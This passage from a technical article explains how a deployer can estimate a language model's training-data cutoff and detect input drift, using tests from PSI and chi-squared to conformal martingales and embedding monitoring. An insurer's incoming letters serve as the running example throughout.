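Cheng and colleagues estimate the effective cutoff with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For a text of N tokens, it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. They collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages and looked for the month with the lowest perplexity. For models trained on the Pile, that month was around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For the RedPajama model it was in mid-2019,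 although the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

RedPajama's training data are public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. New web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and the deduplication software had missed many of them, often because they differed slightly. Similarly, a model with a 2026 cutoff may give the insurance rules of 2023 if most of its training text about insurance rules describes those.

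A model's choice of verb tense can also indicate when its training data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the words "In 2021 there" and compares the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The test is repeated for other years, and the estimate is the first year in which the past tense is less likely. Across 13 base models, the estimates differed from the documented end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The comparison is not quite fair, because the perplexity method looks for the version of Wikipedia that the model matches best, which can be much older than the newest text in the training data. The tense test can also make large errors. A version that asked for the month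 as well gave a date of January 2029 for one model, five years too late.

#### Dating a model from its answers

Both of these methods need probabilities. With answers alone, a deployer can estimate a model's cutoff by testing its knowledge of dated events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly dropped. For Grok 4 this happened in late 2024, in line with the November 2024 cutoff that its vendor, xAI, stated. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its answers got worse from September 2023. The date a model gives when asked for its cutoff can be wrong by a year or more, as in the same paper, where Grok 4 gave November 2023.

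Some models' scores drop at more than one date. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the vendor may have added a limited amount of newer data in a later stage of training. Refusals make the drops harder to interpret, because a vendor can train a model to decline questions about recent events even if the training data covered them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47% of the questions about the middle period.

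In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to newer models, using 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit a curve to the monthly accuracy that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line, and then stays at a low level. Their "boundary" is the first month at the low level. To see how much the boundary depends on the choice of questions, they recalculated it on 1,000 random resamples.

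| Model | Vendor's stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

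The estimated boundaries are close to the stated dates, except for GPT-5.6 Sol. A boundary in June means accuracy was still above its low level in May, so Astra's result suggests only about a month of knowledge beyond the stated date. Vendors also define their dates differently. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data.

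The decline in accuracy can be hard to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37% in January 2025 to 27% in February, when guessing would give 25%. With 200 questions a month, chance can move each figure by about six percentage points either way, which helps explain the wide range in the table. Li and colleagues detected no decline for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B.

Sorting the questions by subject shows roughly what the training data cover. Claude Haiku 5.5's boundary was March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic policy. The insurer could do the same with questions about changes in motor, home and travel insurance rules, though it would need many of them. The results could still be incomplete, because a model may fail to recall facts that were in its training data.

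### Searching training data that the developer has published

A deployer doesn't need to infer what the training data contains if the developer publishes it. For example, a deployer of OLMo 2 can compare its own inputs with a random sample of the training data, and can search the data for particular phrases with tools such as OLMoTrace and infini-gram. Shi, Xiang and colleagues used infini-gram to check that their unseen texts were not in the training data. They split each text into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens and discarded the text if 20% or more of the sequences appeared anywhere in the training data.

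Searching the training data can also reveal gaps that a single cutoff date doesn't show. The documented cutoff for the OLMo 2 base model is December 2023. But *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the data from the first stage of pretraining for texts from the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee, and the latest it found was from November 2022. The earlier date would matter more to a bank using the model to analyse the committee's statements.

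Finding no match doesn't prove that an input is unfamiliar. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly reworded training text no longer matches the original. The insurer's letters could also be very similar to thousands of training texts without sharing a long phrase with any of them. Comparing embeddings of the letters with embeddings of a sample from the training data would better test whether the letters are unfamiliar.

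Public training data might even help the insurer with a model whose data are secret. Duan and colleagues observe that developers commonly collect whatever is available on the web, so separately built datasets tend to overlap. A sample of OLMo 2's data could therefore serve as a rough substitute for the vendor's, but the insurer could not check how the vendor had filtered its web pages or what private data it had added.

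### Using the results in a monitor

An estimated cutoff is the easiest of these results to use. If the insurer's tests suggest that the model's knowledge of insurance law stops in March 2026, the insurer can add later changes in the law to the model's instructions and have clerks check the letters they affect. A letter about a storm in May needs neither step, because sorting it correctly doesn't require information about the storm. The map of subjects can show where to check more letters by hand. For an image classifier with stored layer statistics, synthetic images can help pick out the strangest inputs.

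None of these methods produces a sample of the training distribution, because they don't recover how common each kind of text was. For example, two training sets could both end in March 2026 and cover the same insurance rules, but one has the insurer's own mix of letters and the other has 90% travel letters. Models trained on them could give the same answers to every question used to date the training data.

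## Using the deployer's own past traffic as the reference

Comparing new inputs with past ones lets a deployer detect drift in its own traffic, but not a mismatch between that traffic and the model's training data. The result depends heavily on which past inputs the deployer uses as the baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

The most useful baseline is a period in which people checked a random sample of the model's answers. If the insurer's clerks found the model right on 96% of 500 letters from January, its true accuracy that month was probably between 94% and 97%. But only about 100 of those letters concern travel, and if the model sorted 90 of them correctly, its accuracy on travel letters could be between 83% and 94%. If the proportion of travel letters later rose, more of the traffic would be in the category where the insurer has the least evidence. Clerks could instead check equal numbers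 of letters from each category and weight the results by each category's share of the traffic.

The baseline period should also be ordinary. If it includes a hailstorm, every calm month afterwards will look like drift. The period should cover whole weeks, in case Monday's post differs from Saturday's.

Seasonal changes are harder to deal with. If customers write more travel letters in summer, a January baseline will set off an alarm every July. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) calls the return of an old distribution "reoccurring drift". The insurer can avoid these alarms by comparing July with the previous July. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) tried this on simulated customers whose activity rose and fell over the year. In one simulation, the seasonal peak moved by four months over the course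 of the data. Comparing neighbouring periods falsely showed a decline in 28.7% of rows, while comparing with the same season a year earlier did so in 0.23%. The year-on-year comparison can miss more real declines, though. In one case it caught 70% of them, while comparing neighbouring periods caught 86%. The year-on-year comparison also needs a year of records, which a new deployer doesn't have.

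### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed baseline stays the same until someone replaces it, while a sliding baseline moves forward with the live data. With a sliding baseline, the insurer might always compare this week with last week. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used both kinds on e-commerce data and found that the fixed one took much less computation. A sliding baseline handles seasonal changes well because neighbouring weeks are usually similar, and it can still catch a sudden fault.

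A sliding baseline can miss slow drift because each week's change becomes part of the next week's standard. Suppose the insurer's letters start at 50% motor, 30% home and 20% travel, and travel's share rises by half a percentage point a week at the expense of motor. After 20 weeks, the shares are 40% motor, 30% home and 30% travel. The insurer receives 7,000 letters a week, so half a point is less than the normal chance variation between two weeks. A test of this week's travel share against last week's, with a 5% false alarm rate, will raise an alarm in only about 11% of weeks. That is about two alarms in 20 weeks, compared with the one expected if there were no drift. A test against the original 20% has a 98% chance of raising an alarm by the fourth week, when the travel share reaches 22%.

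A sliding comparison also stops raising the alarm about a sudden change once the baseline consists entirely of changed letters, though the change may still be there. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may miss gradual drift.

The insurer could reasonably keep two baselines, using the hand-checked January data to detect slow drift and the previous week's data to detect sudden faults. If it later accepts a new mix of letters as normal and replaces the January baseline, it should have clerks check a sample again. Otherwise it won't know how accurate the model is on the new baseline.

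### The population stability index and the chi-squared test

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of cases in a set of categories or "bins". It comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether today's borrowers resemble the ones on whom they built a model. If qⱼ is the baseline share of category j and pⱼ is the live share, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

If a share has risen, both factors are positive, and if it has fallen, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the index, and 0 means that the shares are identical. For the insurer's 20 weeks of drift, the sum is:

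| Category | Baseline q | Live p | p − q | ln(p / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Home | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

A common alarm level for the PSI is 0.2, so this change would pass unnoticed. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces such levels to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 calls for no action, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and above 0.25 may require the bank to rebuild its model. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use these levels without considering how often they lead to false alarms or missed changes.

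Pearson's chi-squared test gives a very different impression of the same data. It compares the number of letters observed in each category with the number expected from the baseline:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

On a day with 1,000 letters, the insurer expects 500, 300 and 200 but receives 400, 300 and 300. The statistic is 100²/500 + 0 + 100²/200 = 70. If the mix had not changed, the statistic would exceed 6 on about one day in twenty and would almost never reach 70. Even if some letters are about the same storm and so aren't independent, the mix has almost certainly changed.

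The two results are compatible, because PSI estimates the size of a change and the chi-squared test measures the evidence that there was one. With 10,000 letters in the same proportions, PSI would still be 0.063, but chi-squared would be 700. In large samples, the test can therefore detect changes that hardly anyone would want to investigate. On a month's 30,000 letters, it would raise an alarm if travel letters had risen from 20% to 20.6% and motor letters had fallen by the same amount.

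Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether the change exceeds a tolerance that the user sets in advance, such as five percentage points in any category. The statistic is the same, but the alarm level is calculated from the worst case within the tolerance. For the insurer's 1,000 letters, this raises the alarm level from 6 to about 40. The observed value of 70 is well above that, so the insurer can conclude that at least one category's share has moved by more than five points. For a deployer with plenty of data, this test is a better rule than a fixed PSI level or an ordinary significance test.

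### Why PSI misfires on small batches

PSI is above 0 even when nothing has changed, because the shares in a finite batch never match the baseline exactly. Its expected value is easy to derive when the baseline is very large:

1. For small differences, ln(p / q) is close to (p − q) / q, so each term of the index is close to (p − q)² / q.
2. In a batch of n independent cases, the average value of (p − q)² is q(1 − q) / n.
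3. Dividing by q leaves (1 − q) / n for each bin.
4. The baseline shares add up to 1, so the sum over B bins is (B − 1) / n.

With the insurer's three categories and 1,000 letters a day, this is 0.002. If the insurer instead sorts letters into ten bands by length and monitors a product that brings in 50 letters a day, the expected PSI is 9/50 = 0.18, just below the alarm level even with no drift. A small baseline raises the expected PSI further. With m cases in the baseline, it is about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), following the two-sample result in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022). A baseline no larger than the batch therefore at least doubles it.

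Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured the false alarms on a well-known set of census records with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the records and compared it with the full data. Nothing had drifted, so every alarm was false. Singh computed the PSI with ten bins and set the alarm level at 0.2. The table compares Singh's counts, averaged over five runs, with a prediction from the chi-squared approximation. The prediction assumes that the features are independent and that a high PSI on any one of them triggers the alarm.

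| Batch size | Expected PSI per feature | Predicted days with a false alarm, of 30 | Days in Singh's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | under 0.1 | 1.6 |

The pattern fits the derivation, but the index gave false alarms far more often at 100 and 150 cases than the approximation predicts. Nearly empty bins are a plausible cause. Some software replaces a share of zero with a tiny number such as 0.0001 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If a bin holds 2% of the baseline cases and none of today's, that substitution alone adds about 0.105 to the index. Even with no shift, a batch of 100 cases leaves such a bin empty about 13% of the time.

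Singh's study uses only one dataset, so its finding that PSI stabilizes at around 200 cases is not a general rule. PSI would need larger batches with more bins or rarer categories. The study also reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced the false alarms of other tests, but its tables show identical counts with and without the correction. The PSI result is more trustworthy than the Bonferroni claim because theory and other simulations support it.

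Potgieter and colleagues also simulated the opposite error. They gave the population a real shift, with a true PSI of 0.1 over ten categories, and set the alarm level at 0.25. The alarm went off in 55% of batches of 50 cases but in only 0.03% of batches of 500. The alarm was less likely in larger batches because the measured PSI was usually closer to its true value, which is below the alarm level. Many of the alarms on small batches were therefore due to noise.

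A deployer can correct for this by adjusting the alarm level to the batch. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that the level should be lower for larger samples and higher when there are more bins. For ten bins and a 5% false alarm rate, the chi-squared approximation gives a level of about 0.34 for 50 cases, 0.085 for 200 and 0.017 for 1,000.

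### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

PSI requires someone to choose the bins. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test avoids this for numerical quantities, such as the number of words in a letter. Let F(x) be the share of letters with at most x words. The test statistic is the largest gap between this share in the baseline and in the live data:

D = maxₓ |F_live(x) − F_base(x)|

Suppose that 60% of January's letters have at most 200 words but only 45% of today's do, and that the gap is smaller at every other length. The largest gap, D, is then 0.15. With n letters from today and m from January, the 5% alarm level is about 1.36 √((n + m) / (nm)). This is 0.06 for two samples of 1,000, so a gap of 0.15 is strong evidence of drift. For two samples of 50 it is 0.27, so the same gap could easily be due to chance.

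The KS test doesn't suit the insurer's categories, which have no natural order. It also handles only one feature at a time, and Seldon warns that testing features separately can miss a change in how they occur together. For instance, half of the letters might be long and half might arrive by post, both before and after a change. If the long letters used to come by post and now come through the website, the traffic is different even though both shares are the same.

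### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such joint changes. It needs a measure of similarity between any two inputs, called a kernel. A common choice for inputs represented as lists of numbers is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and σ sets how quickly. The squared MMD is then

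MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are two different baseline inputs, and y and y′ are two different live ones. If both samples come from the same distribution, a January letter resembles a June letter as much as it resembles another January letter, on average, and the result is close to 0. Suppose that the average similarity is 0.50 between January letters, 0.52 between June letters and 0.45 across the two months. Then MMD² = 0.50 + 0.52 − 0.90 = 0.12.

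The value 0.12 can't be interpreted by itself because it depends on the kernel. A permutation test shows how unusual it would be if both sets of letters came from the same distribution. The software pools the two sets, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD². If only three of 999 such shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (3 + 1)/1,000 = 0.004. The kernel still affects the power of the test, because all letters look equally different from one another if σ is far too small and all look alike if it is far too large.

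The test compares every pair of inputs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by splitting the data into small batches and measuring distances only between paired batches. With 5,000 inputs in 50 batches, the method needs about 50,000 times fewer comparisons than a test with 1,000 permutations. It requires the training set, which it compares with both a reference sample and the live data. A deployer could presumably split its own baseline in half and use one part in place of the training set, but the test would then detect only drift from the baseline.

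### The classifier two-sample test

Another way to compare two samples is to train a classifier to tell them apart. The insurer would proceed as follows:

1. Label every January letter "old" and every June letter "new".
2. Train a classifier on part of this mixture to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the letters left out of training.
4. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is better than chance could explain.

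With 500 old and 500 new letters held out, a classifier that had learned nothing useful would usually classify between 47% and 53% of them correctly. It would reach 56% by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. The label is just the letter's date, so clerks don't have to check anything.

To find out what has changed, the insurer can then read the letters that the classifier most confidently labels "new". It should remove dates before training the classifier, which may otherwise learn only that letters mentioning June are from June. Hinder and colleagues add that the choice of classifier determines which changes the test can find. In the example of long letters moving from post to website, a classifier that only adds up separate evidence from length and channel would do no better than chance, while one that considers combinations would detect the change.

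MMD and the classifier test both work on embeddings. A deployer can apply all five comparisons, from PSI to the classifier test, to the model's outputs as well as its inputs.

### Repeated testing

A monitor runs its tests again and again, and the false alarms add up. If the insurer tests 14 independent features every day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm on a day without drift is

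1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

Without a correction, the monitor would raise an alarm about every other day. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each feature to 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, which brings the daily alarm rate back to 5%. It also reduces the test's power. The chance of detecting a rise in travel letters from 20% to 22% on a single day falls from 36% to about 10%.

The correction accounts for testing 14 features but not for repeating the tests every day. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in a 30-day month is still 79%. To keep the chance below 5% for a whole year, the insurer would have to divide 5% by 14 × 365, which gives a threshold of about one in 100,000. The chance of catching the two-point rise on a given day would then be about 0.3%.

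Seldon's software also offers a false discovery rate correction, which allows an expected fraction of the alarms to be false and so gives up less power. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features move together, as the length of a letter and the number of sums of money in it probably do. Sliding windows also create dependence between successive tests. If the insurer tests the latest seven days every morning, each letter is included in seven tests, and one odd day can cause a week of alarms.

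### CUSUM

Tests that treat each day separately throw away useful evidence. Five days in a row at 22% travel letters are more suspicious than one, though none of them alone would reach the 22.5% at which a daily test raises an alarm. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds such small deviations together:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is today's travel share, μ is the baseline share and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at 0, can never fall below it, and triggers an alarm when it passes a level h. Suppose that the insurer sets μ = 20, k = 0.6 and h = 6, all in percentage points:

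| Day | Travel share (%) | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 19 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 22 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 22 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 22 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 22 | 1.4 | 7.0 (alarm) |

If the letters are independent, these settings give a false alarm on average about once in 600 days and catch a lasting rise to 22% after an average of about five days. A daily test with equally rare false alarms would take about ten days to catch the same rise. The insurer would run a second sum in the other direction to catch falls as well.

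The classical theory of CUSUM assumes that the user knows the distribution before and after the change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) objects that in practice people usually don't. The insurer can estimate the pre-change distribution from its baseline, but it has to guess the post-change distribution when it chooses k, and a poor guess slows detection. CUSUM also limits only how often false alarms occur on average, and a monitor that runs for long enough is certain to raise one.

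### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales offer a stronger guarantee and need no reference sample to start. They test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same letters is equally probable. Letters drawn independently from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. If long letters start to arrive in June, the data are no longer exchangeable, because the long letters cluster at the end.

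The method works like a gambler who bets that the order does matter. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe it in steps that the insurer could apply to the length of its letters:

1. Give each new letter a score, here its number of words.
2. Work out the letter's rank, p, which is the share of all letters so far with a lower score. (A random number settles ties.) A rank of 0.9 means that the letter is longer than 90% of them. If the letters are exchangeable, each rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier ranks were.
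3. Before seeing the rank, choose a bet ε between −2 and 2. Positive values bet on long letters and negative ones on short letters.
4. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) after each letter.
5. Raise an alarm if the capital ever reaches 100.

With ε = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a rank of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. Fourteen letters in a row with a rank of 0.9 would raise the capital from 1 to 111 and set off the alarm. If the letters are exchangeable, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This limit holds however many letters arrive, so the insurer doesn't need to correct for testing every day. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that implements such tests.

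Vovk and colleagues tried the method on a wine dataset. They trained models on white wines, then switched the test stream from white to red. One score measured how far each wine lay from the nearest training example, so it needed no labels. With that score, the alarm typically came after 29 red wines. This was a large and sudden change, however, and a deployer would have to measure the distance from its own baseline instead of the training data.

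Exchangeability is a strict assumption. Ordinary weekly and seasonal patterns violate it, so the monitor may well raise an alarm about something the insurer already knows. The monitor can also miss a mismatch with the training data, because a stream that differed from that data from the first letter can still be exchangeable.

#### Capital lost during quiet periods

A gambler who keeps betting while nothing changes will usually lose money, even though the average multiplier is 1. Betting ε = 1 on every letter typically reduces the capital to about 0.01 after 100 ordinary letters, and the gambler has to win this back before a real change can trigger the alarm. Vovk and colleagues therefore combine the martingale with CUSUM, raising an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c since any earlier point. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a guaranteed average of at least c observations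 before a false alarm. At 1,000 letters a day, c = 100 guarantees an average of only a tenth of a day before a false alarm, and the insurer would need c = 365,000 to guarantee a year.

#### Contamination of the comparison pool

The other weakness comes from ranking each letter among all the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 ordinary letters arrive and every later letter is longer than all of those. The first changed letter ranks near 1. But the changed letters join the pool, and after 1,000 of them a typical new letter ranks at about 0.75. After 9,000 it ranks at 0.55, close to the 0.5 that is typical when nothing has changed. A sliding window absorbs drift in much the same way.

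Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, solve this by ranking every new case against a fixed reference sample. Without a correction, this causes false alarms. If the insurer's 500 baseline letters happen to be slightly longer than usual, ordinary letters will keep ranking a little low, and a gambler who bets on low ranks will build up capital even though nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues therefore subtract a correction for this error from every bet. With 500 baseline letters and 95% confidence, the capital then grows steadily only if the average rank is below about 0.44 or above 0.56. A larger baseline makes smaller shifts detectable. With 5,000 letters, the limits narrow to about 0.48 and 0.52.

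Two later papers improve on this method. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids the charge by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on one another. A baseline of n scores divides the number line into n + 1 slots. If nothing has changed, the probability that the t-th new score falls into slot j is (1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t), where Nⱼ is the number of earlier new scores in that slot. The gambler bets against these probabilities instead of assuming that every rank is equally likely. This method reached an 80% detection rate sooner than Shaer and colleagues' method in all of their simulated settings. One version also catches changes in spread. If some letters become much shorter and others much longer, their average rank can stay at 0.5, and a gambler who bets only on the average will miss the change. Kuang and Xia also prove that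 the size of the baseline limits the power of any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution.

In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found that the method of Shaer and colleagues took about nine times as long to detect a shift that came after 4,000 ordinary samples, which is only four days of the insurer's post. They instead divide the starting capital among many gamblers, who each start betting at a different time. A gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing before it. After 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary samples, this method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods. A deployer whose traffic stays stable for months would benefit most from it.

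### Comparing detectors before relying on one

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, remains a common starting point for choosing a test. It compared ways of reducing the dimensionality of images and testing them for shift, but only on single batches, and a deployer also needs to know how a detector behaves over months of monitoring. Newer comparisons use continuous streams. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ran ten detectors on 16 datasets in more than a thousand scenarios, but it used signals of the model's performance, which a deployer without labels doesn't have.

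Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *What Changed?* (2026) tuned several detectors to avoid false alarms on streams without drift, then ran them on streams in which the data changed halfway. The detectors that monitored the model's errors did badly. Two of them raised false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, could be set to raise none, but it then missed every drift in one family of streams. These results suggest that a detector's default settings deserve little trust, though the exact rates may not carry over to a deployer's data because the streams were synthetic, with ten runs each.

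*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Pfahringer, 2026) criticises earlier studies for using oversimplified artificial data and for not explaining how they chose their settings. The paper instead adds controlled changes to seven real datasets, and chooses each detector's settings on datasets other than the one used to test it.

The insurer could do something similar with its own letters. It could first run a detector on several ordinary months and count the false alarms. It could then resample letters from another ordinary month so that travel letters rise from 20% to 30%, either overnight or over 20 weeks, and measure how long the detector takes to raise an alarm. The insurer would learn which changes its monitor is likely to miss, without needing training data or new labels.

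## Monitoring embeddings

Embeddings represent what a letter is about, so they can reveal changes that tests on lengths and categories miss. For example, most of the insurer's letters about home claims might concern burst pipes in one month and break-ins in the next, while the lengths of the letters and the mix of motor, home and travel claims stay the same.

### How text and images become embeddings

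A text encoder splits a letter into tokens and gives each token a list of numbers. The network's layers then adjust each list based on the other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers in a letter about a loan than in one about a flooded river. Many systems average these adjusted lists to get one list for the whole letter. Two letters about burst pipes should get similar numbers even if they share few words. Image encoders often cut a picture into small squares, treat them like tokens, and add an extra token whose final list represents the whole picture.

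The default length is 3,072 numbers in Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for the company's embedding service. It recommends comparing two embeddings by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, a and b, is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If both have length 1, as Google's embeddings do by default, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45.

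The deployer has to embed the baseline and the live data with the same settings. Google's newer model takes an instruction at the start of each text, such as "classification" or "clustering", and changing it changes the embedding. The model also accepts at most 8,192 tokens. For PDF files, it drops anything beyond that without warning, so a monitor could miss a change near the end of a long document.

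### Choosing an encoder

The most relevant embeddings come from inside the monitored model, because its answers depend on them. A deployer with the weights can extract these, but a hosted language model usually returns only text. A deployer without the weights could use an embedding service, which runs a separate model even if the same vendor sells it, or download an open encoder and run it on its own computers.

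A separate encoder may respond to changes that don't affect the monitored model, such as a new letterhead, and miss changes that do. For a monitor that has to run for years, the main advantage of a downloaded encoder is that it stays the same until the insurer replaces it.

### Why an encoder update invalidates the baseline

Google describes the embeddings of its two current models as "incompatible", so anyone who upgrades must re-embed all existing data. Both models return 3,072 numbers by default, so software can compare old embeddings with new ones without an error.

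Comparing embeddings from two versions of an encoder is meaningless because an embedding's numbers matter only in relation to other embeddings from the same version. Suppose an encoder returns two numbers and gives a January letter the embedding (1, 0). An updated encoder could rotate every embedding by 90 degrees and give the same letter (0, 1). All distances between letters would stay the same, so the new encoder would be as good as the old one. But the letter would now be 1.41 away from its stored embedding, and the monitor would raise an alarm even if customers sent the same letters again.

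The insurer can solve this by embedding the January letters again, if it kept them. If it stored only the embeddings, perhaps to avoid holding personal data, it has lost its baseline. A vendor can also force the change by retiring a model. Requests to three Cohere embedding models have failed since 4 April 2026, according to the company's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026).

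Another option is to learn a map from the new encoder's embeddings to the old one's. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports that such a map kept 95–99% of the search quality of a full re-embedding. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a map is worth using only if it beats keeping the old encoder. In a typical upgrade tested there, the old encoder found 94.7% as many relevant documents as the new one, while the best of five kinds of map reached only 64% and a simple rotation reached 47%. Maps beat the old encoder only between two encoders of the same family, and then by a negligible margin.

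Both papers are about search, but a map that misplaces the nearest documents would probably also distort a monitor's distances. Search companies consider maps because they may have hundreds of millions of documents to re-embed. The insurer has only a few thousand baseline letters, so it has little reason to risk using a map.

### Comparing batches

The simplest batch method measures the distance between the average January embedding and the average June embedding. Evidently AI, a monitoring software company, included this method in a comparison of ways to detect embedding drift. It takes little compute, but it has two serious blind spots.

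#### Changes that leave the average in place

Suppose each embedding is a single number. In January, half the letters are at −1 and half are at +1. In June, every letter is at 0. The average is 0 in both months, although no June letter is like any January letter.

The spread has changed, however, from a standard deviation of 1 to 0. The Fréchet distance takes both into account. For a single number, its square is

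(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. Here it is 0 + 1 = 1, so the monitor would detect the change. For longer embeddings, the spread becomes a covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together.

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) introduces DriftLens, a monitor that summarises each window of data by the average and covariance of its embeddings. It sets its alarm level by drawing random windows from the reference data and measuring how much they differ by chance. DriftLens did better than earlier detectors in 11 of 13 tests on text, images and speech. It was designed to use the monitored model's own embeddings and training data, but a deployer could use a separate encoder and baseline dataset instead.

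#### New kinds of input that are rare

Suppose letters about pets start to make up 1% of the traffic. If the old average embedding is μ and the average embedding of the pet letters is ν, the new average is 0.99μ + 0.01ν, which is 1% of the way from μ to ν.

Chance variation can easily hide this shift. If distance is measured in units where a typical letter, including a typical pet letter, is 1 away from the average, then the average of 1,000 independent letters is typically off by 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The pet letters add a shift of 0.01, usually in an unrelated direction, which raises the total to about √(0.032² + 0.01²) = 0.033. Hardly any monitor would react to that increase. With a week's 7,000 letters, the pet letters raise the distance from about 0.012 to 0.016, which is easier to notice.

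The insurer can also compute a separate average for each category the model predicts, as DriftLens does. If the model classifies all the pet letters as home claims, they make up about 3% of that category, and its average moves three times as far as the overall average. The insurer also learns which category to look at.

#### Shares of clusters

The insurer can also sort the January embeddings into, say, 50 clusters of similar letters, assign each June letter to the nearest cluster, and compare each cluster's share of the letters in the two months. It can use the chi-squared test for this, as it did for the three claim categories. A rise in one cluster is easier to explain than a distance between averages, because staff can read the letters in that cluster.

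Clusters based only on January's letters can still miss new kinds of letter. In the example with letters at −1 and +1, the June letters at 0 are equally far from both clusters. If the software splits them evenly, each cluster's share of letters stays the same. The insurer should also track the distance from letters to their nearest cluster, which would rise from 0 in January to 1 in June.

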